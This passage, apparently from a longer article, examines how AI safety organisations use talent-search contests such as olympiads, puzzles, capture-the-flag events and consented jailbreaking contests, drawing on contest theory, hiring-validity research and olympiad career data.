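# Contests as a way to find people for AI safety work

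## What a talent-search contest is

A talent-search contest is one whose organiser wants to find talented people, whether or not their entries are useful. In AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, organisations have used such contests to look for researchers, engineers and testers whose ability would not show on a CV. Many of the jobs are in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This work draws on machine learning, mathematics and computer security, and people enter it from all three fields.

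The contests set five kinds of task. Mathematics and logic contests pose problems with definite answers. Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) come from computer security. Contestants solve a security problem, such as breaking into a deliberately weak server, to find a secret string, the flag, which they submit for points. In jailbreaking contests, contestants try to get an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's consent, and jailbreaking with that consent is one form of it. For research-proposal prizes, contestants write up an idea on an open problem for judges to read. In engineering challenges, everyone builds or improves the same thing, and the results are scored by a measured quantity, such as running time or error.

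AI agents complicate all five. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Contestants can now use one to do much of the solving. In 2025 an agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A contestant's score may therefore reflect the software's work as well as their own.

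### Four things that resemble it

Whether a contest is a talent search depends on the organiser's purpose, so two contests with identical rules can be classified differently. As a rough test, a contest is a talent search if the organiser would rather lose the entries than the names of the people who sent them.

An organiser who offers a prize for solving a problem cares more about getting a solution than about learning who can find one. For example, in June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that does theoretical alignment research, offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms that estimate a randomly generated neural network's average output from its weights (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). ARC encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like, does not require them to understand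 the code those models write, and does not mention hiring. It wants the best algorithm, and it thinks that seeing how far language models get is a useful experiment in itself.

ALTER, another alignment non-profit, ran a prize with much the same form but the opposite priority. It offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution, submitted before October 2023, to one mathematical programme within alignment research. It would pay only if the judges' scores came to at least 12 points out of 16. But the organiser called hiring people to continue the work "my foremost reason for organizing this prize". The announcement promised contestants no mentorship, and described it as an advantage that the process would pick out researchers who can work with minimal guidance.

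A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw in a product. It usually has no closing date or ranking, and someone who reports one serious flaw and never comes back has delivered everything the company paid for. Jailbreaking contests are similar, but a successful attack can serve as an audition as well as earn a payment. At Gray Swan, an AI security company, AI developers sponsor prizes for tricking models into breaking their rules, and the company invites top performers to join its testing work for clients (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

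Fellowships also use applications to find people, but they ask mostly for a record and a statement from someone who has already decided to seek a place. Applicants to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, start with a form that takes one to two hours. Those who advance then face some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. In a contest, entrants submit work first, and organisers look at their history later, if at all. One programme can use both methods. SPAR, a part-time research programme that admits people by application, holds a Demo Day where participants can win cash prizes. It lists these prizes, along with jobs in AI safety, among past participants' outcomes.

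A private hiring test can use the same task as a contest, but the employer decides who takes it, often after reading CVs, and keeps the scores private. Anthropic had a take-home test of this kind for performance engineers, who make software run faster on AI chips. It later released the original version as an open challenge and invited anyone who could beat its Claude Opus 4.5 model to get in touch. The same task could then reach people who had never thought of applying.

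A contest can seek both solutions and talented people with little trouble until a rule, such as one on AI help, has to favour one aim over the other. ARC benefits equally from a winning algorithm whether a person or an AI agent finds it, but an organiser who wanted to know which contestant could have found it unaided learns much less if an agent did.

### Why AI safety organisations turned to contests

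In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, and valued either above credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). MATS describes these findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. If they are roughly right, a capable person who has never worked with anyone in the field cannot supply the evidence that employers trust most. An open contest at least gives that person some work to show them.

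AI safety organisations also say they want outsiders. Anthropic tells applicants to its AI safety research fellowship that they don't need a PhD, published papers or previous machine learning experience, and it reports successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of routes into the field, finds that most of its listed programmes make similar statements. When ARC was hiring in early 2022, it welcomed people with no research background. The best attacker on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer.

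Who actually gets in is another matter. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference or something equivalent. The scoring of applications can push the same way. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a breakdown of the summer 2026 round, gives the formula for the largest track: 50% research skills, 35% technical execution, 15% soft skills. MATS multiplied the research part by 1.0 for applicants whose experience matched their chosen projects directly, by 0.85 for adjacent experience and by 0.60 for distant experience. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1. An applicant from a distant field with perfect marks everywhere then gets

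0.50 × 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.80,

and ranks below a direct match who scored 0.85 on every part. That may well be a sound bet about the average applicant. It is a bad one about the exceptional outsider, and the exceptional outsider is the person a talent-search contest exists to find.

Hiring also takes up senior staff's time. The people MATS interviewed named a shortage of researchers who can supervise others as a major bottleneck. Each can take on only a few juniors before quality drops, so organisations look for people who need hardly any supervision, and the same senior researchers have to identify them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was an extreme case in early 2022. *ARC is hiring!* describes an organisation with two research staff that hoped to add one or two more, using a two-hour interview followed by a full day on site. Fifty first interviews would have taken a hundred hours.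 Anthropic developed its take-home test for a similar reason, after a public call for performance engineers in November 2023 brought in more promising candidates than its normal interviews could handle.

The number of applicants has grown since then. The table below compares MATS with three other programmes. SPAR's numbers come from Kairos (2026), the organisation that runs it. The numbers for Anthropic's fellowship come from *Roadmap*, which relies on a post on X, and those for the PhD fellowship come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026).

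| Programme | Round | Applications | Places | Places per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| SPAR | Latest round in 2026 | 6,000 | "well over 500" expected | 8% or more |
| Anthropic Fellows | Autumn 2025 | more than 2,000 | 32 | at most 1.6% |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |

The percentages are only loosely comparable, since MATS counts offers and Anthropic's figure is based on people who took part. Pivotal Research, which runs another fellowship, tells its applicants that it typically accepts around 3% and that programmes like its own accept between 1% and 5%. Most of the rates in the table are higher, and only Anthropic's fellowship falls within that range.

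The number of places has also grown, but more slowly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records 1,454 completed applications for the summer 2025 cohort and 2,210 a year later (the table's figure is lower because it leaves out seven duplicates), a rise of 52%. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows, and a year later MATS made 126 offers, so places rose by at most 29%. SPAR's applications went from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos thinks that many of the new applications are of lower quality, and that the number of good ones has also risen, though less quickly. If so, there are more strong applicants to find than before, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

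A single SPAR project drew 249 applications in autumn 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than forty hours for a mentor who also has research to do. Kairos says the amount of interest forced it to automate much of its screening. MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly missed a minimum bar, then made most of the remaining cuts using scores that a language model assigned from written rubrics. Of the 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the mentors. A contest can reduce the reading in a different way. If a program can check the entries, ranking another thousand people takes the organiser little extra work, and the ranking is based on something they did rather than on how they described themselves. Contests for research proposals lack this advantage, because somebody still has to read the entries.

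It is unclear whether the field needs more searching of this kind. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the largest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists, people who can start and run projects. The five kinds of task above test little of that ability. The interviews by MATS also point to a shortage of technical people, specifically those who can choose a promising research direction and carry it through without constant guidance. A contest helps with that shortage only if its task requires the same ability.

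### From 2017 to 2026

In November 2017 Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize, which offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment and was funded by the researcher Paul Christiano. They said they wanted more and better work on the problem. No organisation backed the prize, so it did not lead to a job. It ran until 2019, according to LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. By early 2022 Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to answer honestly about what it knows. A major purpose, according to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and ARC was recruiting researchers in the same months. ALTER's prize closed in October 2023. Gray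 Swan opened its jailbreaking platform in September 2024, when most of the targets were chatbots. In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, an engineering challenge in training very small language models; ARC launched its estimation challenge in June; and Gray Swan rebuilt its platform in October around attacks on AI agents. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), a weekend research hackathon on groups of interacting agents, followed in November. Its sign-up form has an optional box for the entrant's current job, with a prompt to add whether they are open to new roles.

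## How a contest filters people: entry, scores and error

A talent-search contest filters people in two steps. First, people decide whether to enter and how much work to put in. Then the organiser ranks the entrants by score and contacts some of those near the top. Contests miss capable people at both steps, and better scoring doesn't help find those who never entered. Economists study entry and effort in contest theory, and psychologists who research hiring study what scores can predict.

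### Who enters, and how hard they try

The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each entrant spends some amount of effort, measured in money, and wins with a probability equal to their share of everybody's effort. Someone who spends x while the others spend X in total can expect to gain

V·x/(x + X) − x,

where V is the prize. Another dollar of effort is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected prize. That stops when V·X/(x + X)² = 1. If all n entrants are identical, X is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

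x = V(n − 1)/n².

For a prize of $20,000, each entrant puts in effort worth $1,800 if there are 10 entrants and about $100 if there are 200. If an hour of their time is worth $50, that is 36 hours of work each in the smaller field and two in the larger. Total effort hardly changes ($18,000 against $19,900), so the larger field gives the organiser many more people to consider but much less evidence of what each can do.

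The formula rests on strong assumptions, which Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out in a more general form. It assumes that entrants are equally able, value the prize equally and don't mind risk, and that each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last. It also assumes a single prize whose value does not depend on how hard people work. Corchón's version has a parameter for how strongly effort affects the result, which the calculation above sets to 1. At 0.5, effort halves, to $900 and $50. Erratic judging would therefore reduce effort as well as make the scores noisier.

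In the same model, each entrant can expect to gain V/n² after subtracting the value of their effort, which is $200 in a field of 10 and 50 cents in a field of 200. If reading the rules and setting up takes $50 worth of time, entering brings no net gain once there are 20 entrants. Contests that attract hundreds must therefore be drawing people who want something besides the money, such as a job or an enjoyable weekend, or people who overestimate their chances.

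Overconfidence is a concern for a talent search because it affects who enters. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that it does this by raising a person's perceived chance of winning and by changing how much effort everyone makes after entering. The paper also shows that the total cost of effort can exceed the prize when there are enough sufficiently overconfident players. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many experiments in which people spent more than the theory predicts, so each entrant in a real field of 200 would probably put in more than $100 worth of effort. If confidence decides who enters, capable people who doubt themselves will stay out, and they are false negatives just as much as capable entrants whom the contest rejects.

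Free time has a similar effect. Suppose two people are equally skilled, but one gives up half as much as the other for each hour spent on the contest, perhaps because one is a student on holiday and the other has a job and children. In the Tullock model, the student puts in twice the effort and wins two times out of three. An organiser who sees only the result would conclude that the student was more skilled.

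### One large prize or many small ones

In 1902 Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000) point out in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* that he never said what the organiser wanted to achieve. They assume the organiser wants as much total effort as possible. In their model, each entrant privately knows their own ability, the highest effort always wins, and the next highest takes second prize.

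A single prize is best if each extra hour of effort is no harder for entrants than the last. If each extra hour is harder, several prizes can be better, depending on the number of entrants and the spread of their abilities. The second case seems more realistic for people with jobs, who have to give up sleep to spend a tenth hour a week on a contest.

This is because prizes affect strong and weak entrants differently. A larger first prize makes everyone try harder, especially the strongest. A larger second prize makes the strongest entrants ease off, since coming second is now less of a loss, but makes middling and weak entrants try harder, since they might realistically win it. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how burdensome extra effort is for entrants. Moldovanu and Sela give the example of an exam in which the top student gets an A and everyone else fails, so most students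 wouldn't bother to study.

A talent search needs to rank entrants correctly, and in the model any split of the prize money does this because effort always rises with ability. The split matters once scores depend partly on luck or people can choose not to enter. One large prize widens the gap between the best entrants and the rest, so luck is less likely to reverse their order. But an organiser who wants 20 names also has to measure people around twentieth place, who need a reason to try. If the top 20 get interviews and the entrants want the job, those interviews already work as 20 equal prizes, however the organiser splits the cash.

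In this model, "ability" means only that effort is less of a burden to a person, so someone with free evenings counts as able. Results about attracting "able" contestants may therefore be partly about attracting people with time.

Organisers also compete with each other for entrants. A larger prize attracts strong contestants, but they also have reason to avoid a field full of rivals. Azmat and Möller (2018), in *The Distribution of Talent Across Contests*, find that strong contestants all choose the contest with the larger prize only when they are a small share of the population. As their share grows, more of them avoid the competition, and the contest with the smaller prize can end up with the stronger field. Azmat and Möller tested these predictions on a panel of contest choices covering 20 years.

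This gives some support for large prizes in AI safety while capable people are scarce. It also suggests that a small contest may still attract good people once a famous one is crowded with them.

### From a score to a shortlist

Three quantities determine how well a shortlist turns out. Validity is the correlation between contest scores and the later work performance they are meant to predict. The base rate is the share of entrants who could do the work well. The selection ratio is the share of entrants the organiser picks.

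Suppose 1,000 people enter, 50 of them are capable, and the organiser picks the top 20. The base rate is 5% and the selection ratio 2%. Suppose also that score and ability are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes how one rises on average with the other. Ability here stands for how well the person would do the job. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the capable are those above 1.645 in ability, and the organiser picks those above 2.054 in score. For an entrant with score s and a contest with validity r, the chance of being capable is

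Φ((r·s − 1.645)/√(1 − r²)),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. Averaging this over everyone above the cut-off gives the expected number of capable people on the shortlist. The table also shows a shortlist of 100.

| Validity | Capable among the top 20 | Capable people missed | Capable among the top 100 | Capable people missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
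| 0 (chance) | 1 (5%) | 49 | 5 (5%) | 45 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 (17%) | 47 | 12 (12%) | 38 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 (31%) | 44 | 19 (19%) | 31 |
| 1 (perfect) | 20 (100%) | 30 | 50 (50%) | 0 |

A score with a validity of 0.3 more than triples the yield of a random draw. But about five out of six people on that shortlist are not capable, and the contest has missed 47 of the 50 who are. Even a perfect score would miss 30 of them, because the shortlist has only 20 places. Rejection is therefore weak evidence about a person's ability. An organiser who can handle a longer shortlist finds far more of the capable entrants, but has to look through many more people who aren't.

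The entry step can matter as much as the scoring. In a contest with 1,000 entrants and a validity of 0.3, raising the share of capable entrants from 5% to 10% by advertising in better places would raise the capable share of the top 20 from 17% to 28%. Raising the validity to 0.5 instead would do only slightly better. Publicity that doubled the field to 2,000 but left the share of capable entrants at 5% would raise the capable share of the top 20 only to 19%.

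Enlarging the field may help even less if entrants respond to the odds. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, study contestants who can choose how much risk to take. When only a tiny fraction win, a mediocre entrant who plays safe will lose, so it makes sense to take a big risk, and some of those risks succeed. Fang and Noe show that this gambling limits what an organiser can gain from a larger field. They also find that lowering the bar makes gambling less tempting and so ties selection more closely to ability. This is a second argument for the longer shortlist, at least where entrants can gamble, as they can by proposing a wild research idea.

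### Why several problems beat one

Reliability is how closely the results would agree if the same people took two equivalent versions of the contest. A contest that depends on a single insight usually has low reliability. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entrants are capable, and each of them has a 50% chance of finding the insight, while everyone else has a 5% chance. About 25 capable people and 47 others would solve the problem, so only about a third of the solvers would be capable.

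If the organiser sets five such problems and picks everyone who solves at least three, half of the capable people (25) still get through, but only about one of the others does, which removes nearly all the false leads.

That example flatters the method. It divides people into two sharp groups and treats the problems as independent, so that someone who misses one trick is no more likely to miss the next. Five problems that all need the same trick amount to one problem. A more general formula allows for overlap between problems. If each has validity v on its own and any two correlate at c, the average of k problems has validity

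v·√(k/(1 + (k − 1)c)).

With v = 0.25 and c = 0.2, five problems give a correlation of 0.42 and ten give 0.47. No number of problems could raise it above 0.56, because adding problems averages out luck but doesn't remove the difference between what the problems measure and what the job requires. The problems also have to be hard enough that few entrants reach the maximum score, since the scores can't show differences among those who do.

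### Which format finds the strongest player

Most contests give everyone the same tasks and rank the results. Sports also use knockouts, in which losers go home, and round-robins, in which everyone plays everyone. *Three prominent tournament formats* (Ryvkin and Ortmann, 2006) compares all three by their predictive power, the likelihood that the best player wins. Predictive power depends on the format, the spread of abilities and the amount of noise, and the organiser's best choice also depends on the costs of time and measurement. When abilities have fat tails, so that extreme talents are fairly common, the predictive power of knockouts and round-robins can rise as well as fall as the field grows.

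How often a contest picks the best player depends on its format and the number of matches. Suppose there are 16 players, one of whom beats any of the others 80% of the time, while the rest are evenly matched. In a knockout, the best player must win four matches in a row, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. A round-robin finds that player about three times in four, but takes 120 matches instead of 15. An organiser who can run that many would do better with a knockout in which each tie is the best of seven games. The best player then wins 87% of the time, and the contest takes at most 105 games.

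Hiring organisations rarely want to find a single champion, though, and a knockout gives little information about anyone else. Even if the better player always wins, the second-best of 16 players in a random draw reaches the final only 53% of the time, because otherwise they meet the best player earlier. An organisation looking for 20 people would do better to give every entrant the same set of tasks and use any spare time for more tasks.

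### What happens after the contest

People who top a ranking tend to be both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the job. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the example, the top 20 score on average 2.42 standard deviations above the field's mean. Their average ability is that figure multiplied by the validity, r, which gives 0.73 standard deviations when r is 0.3 and 1.21 when r is 0.5. Both are below the 1.645 threshold for being capable. Even the winner, with an expected score of about 3.2, has only a 24% chance of being capable when r is 0.3 and roughly an even chance when r is 0.5.

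An organiser who expects the winners to be as exceptional at work as they were in the contest will be disappointed, and may blame laziness or a bad fit. But this can happen without any change in the winners, because luck helped raise their contest scores. A second task before any offers were made would have given a more accurate picture, since luck on that task would be independent of luck in the contest.

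An organiser who hires only the top scorers will find it hard to check whether the contest worked. The hires all have high scores, so there is little difference left to compare, a problem called restriction of range. Selecting the top 2% shrinks the standard deviation of scores to a third, so a true validity of 0.5 shows up as a correlation of about 0.19, and a validity of 0.3 as 0.10. If the organiser hires 20 people and compares their scores with their performance a year later, chance alone will often produce correlations of 0.2 in either direction. The organiser could easily conclude that an excellent contest was worthless. The problem gets worse as the contest becomes more selective, unless the organiser also tries out some people with middling scores.

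A second difficulty is measuring performance. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, which weakens any correlation with their ratings. Researchers use formulas to correct for both problems, but there is a large dispute in the psychology of hiring over how big the corrections should be.

### What other hiring tests predict

For many years the usual reference was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, who put the validity of general cognitive ability tests at 0.51 and that of work samples, tests that use tasks like those in the job, at 0.54. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many such figures were too high. The table compares the estimates. Because validity varies between employers and jobs, the last column gives the value that about 90% of settings should exceed, taken from *Revisiting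 the design of selection systems in light of new findings* by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
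| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

For ability tests, the disagreement is over the correction for restricted range. The studies behind the 1998 figure found an average correlation of 0.28. Allowing for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for restricted range then raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction but reject the second, because it treated workers as if they had been hired on their test scores. Most of the studies had tested people who already held the job and had been hired on some other basis. If an employer picks the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores shrinks to 60% of its original size. If the employer picks people by something else that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, the spread stays at 90% or more in all but very selective hiring.

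Critics quickly challenged the new estimate. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* argues that many studies of existing employees report the spread of test scores, that this spread is often visibly narrow, and that researchers should correct for it whatever its cause. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* says that employers have used ability tests widely, so many people in those studies may well have got their jobs partly through one. It also objects that the estimate ignores how complex the jobs were, which matters here because research is complex work.

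Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object to the ranking because some of its figures are corrected for restricted range and others aren't, so a gap between two methods may come from the correction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these complaints have nothing to do with their principle of leaving out a correction when there is no sound basis for one. The argument continued in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defended the continued use of the tests.

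Newer data support the lower figures, though they don't settle the argument about corrections. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a validity of 0.22. In the example of 1,000 entrants, if a contest predicted as well as an ability test, the top 20 would include two or three capable people at that validity and about six at the 1998 value. Under either figure, most of the shortlist would be people who could not do the job well.

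None of these figures comes from a contest. The closest comparisons are ability tests for puzzle contests and work samples for engineering contests. The estimate for work samples comes from 54 studies, 53 of which tested people already in the job. A contest open to strangers, who may not know the trade, might do better or worse. For a well-made contest, 0.3 seems a fair default and 0.5 an optimistic case.

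Contests also differ from most jobs in how long people have to keep going. In a 2023 article, Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, what someone can do when trying their hardest for a short time, from typical performance, their average over a long period. They expect ability to predict typical performance less well, because it depends on effort as well as skill. Their example of maximum performance comes from the US Army, where trained observers watched soldiers do set tasks such as repairing a radio. A weekend contest looks much more like that than like a year of research.

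Selection methods work better together. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods combined reach a validity of 0.61, well above any one of them. Combining just two also helps. If an ability test has a validity of 0.31, a structured interview has a validity of 0.42, and the two correlate at 0.30 (a figure from the older literature), the best weighted combination has a validity of 0.46. If an organiser could interview all 1,000 entrants and select using both methods, 28% of the top 20 would be capable, compared with 17% for a contest with validity 0.3 alone.

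Interviewing 1,000 people is impractical, but interviewing only the top 20 misses most of the capable entrants. A contest with validity 0.3 has 12 capable people in its top 100 and between three and four in its top 20. The organiser would therefore do better to use the scores as a rough first filter and interview as far down the ranking as staff time allows.

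## Mathematics olympiads and logic puzzles

Mathematics olympiads and recruiting puzzles test problem-solving without requiring experience of the job. The evidence is mostly anecdotal for puzzles but better for olympiads, because economists have tracked the careers of thousands of contestants.

### What the problems ask of a solver

The best-known olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students under 20. Each country sends up to six students, usually chosen through regional and national rounds. The students work alone on six problems in geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

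The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, asked for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified, whatever whole number n is. A fraction simplifies only if some number larger than 1 divides both its top and its bottom. Any such number would also have to divide three times the bottom minus twice the top, which is

3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1.

No number larger than 1 divides 1, so the fraction never simplifies. The proof takes one line once the solver thinks of combining the two expressions. Someone who tries one value of n after another will never prove this. Today's problems are much harder and usually need several such ideas.

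In a recruiting puzzle, the solver also has to guess what the setter had in mind. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, set one in November 2000. *Solution of the November 2000 GCHQ Challenge* (Kuhn, 2000) explains the last step, in which the solver has a string of 47 ones and zeros and five phrases: fun, rewarding, worthwhile, challenging, a great location. Writing 1 for each consonant and 0 for each vowel turns the first five letters, F-U-N-R-E, into 10110. The string begins 11000. Putting 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree gives 01110, which is 14 in binary, and the fourteenth letter is N. Decoding the rest the same way gives the message "now call us". The arithmetic is simple, so the difficulty lies in thinking of the method.

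Mathematical research differs from both olympiads and logic puzzles. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, point out that mathematicians also have to form concepts and hypotheses. Olympiad contestants know that each problem has a solution, and they have to find it quickly, without books or colleagues.

### Puzzles that recruited people

Twenty-five people gathered in the *Daily Telegraph* newsroom in January 1942 to try to solve a cryptic crossword in 12 minutes. According to Gale's *Cracking the Enigma Code* (2016), they came because a Mr Gavin had claimed nobody could do it. Michael Smith (1998) says the newspaper was responding to a request for a contest to help find codebreakers for Bletchley Park, which was desperate for staff. Five people finished in time. The quickest took just over six minutes but had misspelt a word, so the organisers disqualified him.

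The accounts also differ on whom the War Office contacted afterwards. Gale says that it wrote to the four successful solvers and recruited them. Smith says that it contacted every participant, and describes the case of Stanley Sedgewick, who was one word short when the bell rang. Several weeks later a colonel in military intelligence invited him to a meeting and told him, in Sedgewick's paraphrase, that "chaps with twisted brains like mine" might suit a certain kind of war work. Sedgewick passed an interview, trained in Bedford and went to work on German weather codes. He learned only around the end of the war that the weather codes had helped his colleagues break into the German navy's Enigma cipher.

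A strict cut-off would have excluded him. He had solved that day's newspaper puzzle on the train in under 12 minutes, so he might well have finished a different crossword. The recruiters seem to have used the contest only as a rough first filter and made the decision by interview.

At most 25 people came to Bletchley Park through the crossword. The historian Chris Smith told Anglotopia (2026) that Bletchley had about 10,000 staff by January 1945, most of them young women who ran machines, handled communications and did administrative work. The puzzle-solving academics it is famous for probably numbered in the hundreds and came largely from universities.

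GCHQ, the successor to the Bletchley organisation, put a code on an anonymous website in 2011 and publicised it through Facebook and Twitter. It wanted to reach beyond Oxford and Cambridge, according to *Code-cracking puzzle for wannabe British spies* (2011). Solving the code did not put anyone ahead of other applicants, and a spokesman quoted by TheBlaze (2011) said only that solvers probably had an aptitude for the work. The puzzle was therefore closer to an advertisement than a test. The job's starting salary was £25,000, and one solver complained to a reporter that the country paid passport-stampers the same (Darknet, 2011). The same man had bypassed a security hole that GCHQ had deliberately left in the last stage, so a correct answer did not show that the solver had used the skill the stage was built around.

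Another GCHQ challenge drew more than 400,000 visits, and about 1% of visitors solved it, according to Vigilance. That suggests up to 4,000 solvers, which is too many to interview, and a pass-or-fail puzzle gives no way to rank them. The youngest solver was 13, although applicants had to be 18. The average solving time was 168 hours, which is presumably elapsed time rather than time spent on the puzzle.

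A harder puzzle has the opposite problem, because very few people solve it. GCHQ's director sent one out with the agency's Christmas card in 2015, for fun and to raise money for charity. More than half a million people tried it and three came close to a full solution, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Alumnus wins GCHQ Christmas puzzle* (2016). One of the three made a living from quizzes, and the best puzzle-solvers may be the people who have practised the most. Many others worked in online teams, some of which wrote small programs to test combinations, according to GCHQ (2016). An organiser who received a correct answer from such a team would not know which members to contact. All these figures count visits and solutions, not hires.

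Trading firms also use puzzles to attract mathematically minded people. Jane Street posts a new one on its website every month. More recently, it has set puzzles in which solvers get a neural network's weights and have to work out what the network computes. These are closer to a work sample than a crossword is, because solving one is a small piece of interpretability research, the branch of alignment research that tries to explain how networks produce their outputs.

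*alyssavance's Shortform* (2022) proposed a similar scheme for AI safety, which would pay $1,000 to $5,000 to anyone who solved a very hard problem, such as one at IMO gold-medal level or a hacking challenge, and wasn't already a recognised expert. Entrants might also have to be under 25 and not at an elite university. The aim was to find capable people whom elite admissions had missed. But AI models have been able to solve most IMO problems since 2025, so a bounty for answers sent in from home would no longer identify these people. The IMO still can, because its contestants are supervised.

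### Olympiad scores and later research

Agarwal and Gaule studied all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. They matched each person to databases of mathematics PhDs, publications and citations, and to lists of Fields medallists and of speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where speaking is an honour. They then compared people from the same country and year who had scored differently.

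Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Overall, 22% of participants earned a mathematics PhD. The standard deviation of scores was 11 points, so a participant who scored one standard deviation above someone from the same country would be about 11 percentage points more likely to earn the PhD and would have about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the harder problems predicted these outcomes more strongly than points on the easier ones, which is another reason to set hard problems.

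These results can be turned into a rough validity. Multiplying the effect per point by the spread of scores, and dividing by the spread of the outcome, gives

0.01 × 11 / √(0.22 × 0.78) ≈ 0.27.

This correlation is close to the 0.3 that seemed a fair default for a well-made contest. It is approximate because the effect per point is rounded and the comparison holds country and year fixed. National contests had already selected the students studied, so the correlation would probably be higher among all students.

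Whether someone takes a PhD depends partly on taste, though. Someone who left mathematics to start a company or study biology counts as having produced no mathematics, so the scores partly predict who stayed in the field. About 8% of participants won gold, and the study found that 145 of them, roughly four in ten, had a mathematics PhD. Most of the others presumably used their ability elsewhere, and an AI safety organisation might want to recruit them.

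In the study, an IMO gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate of a top-ten mathematics department. This estimate is based on few people, since only about nine participants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal. An IMO medal may also have helped some of them get into good universities. That matters less for a talent search than for a theory of genius, because a score can be useful for choosing people even if it predicts success partly through the opportunities it brings.

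Olympiad contestants from poor countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of this gap comes from weaker universities, money or different preferences. Many of these people left mathematics even though the contest had identified them. The contest also missed many others. Rich countries had about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals, and even in 2018 only 10% of contestants were women.

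A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), also covers the olympiads in physics, chemistry, informatics (programming) and biology. Of 2,125 people who won major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023, 5% had competed in one of the five international olympiads, although many of the others went to school when olympiads were small. One in 56 IMO gold medallists and about one in 150 silver medallists had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful of ten leading universities.

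IMO contestants won 82% of the prizes that went to olympiad contestants. Informatics contestants won 10, physics contestants 9, chemistry contestants one and biology contestants none. Informatics is probably the closest of the five subjects to AI work, but its top scorers were also less likely than those in mathematics to earn a PhD (46% against 65%). Perhaps more of them went into industry, where scientific prizes are a poor measure of achievement. Agarwal and colleagues note that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had taken part in olympiads.

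### The programming-contest winners at Google

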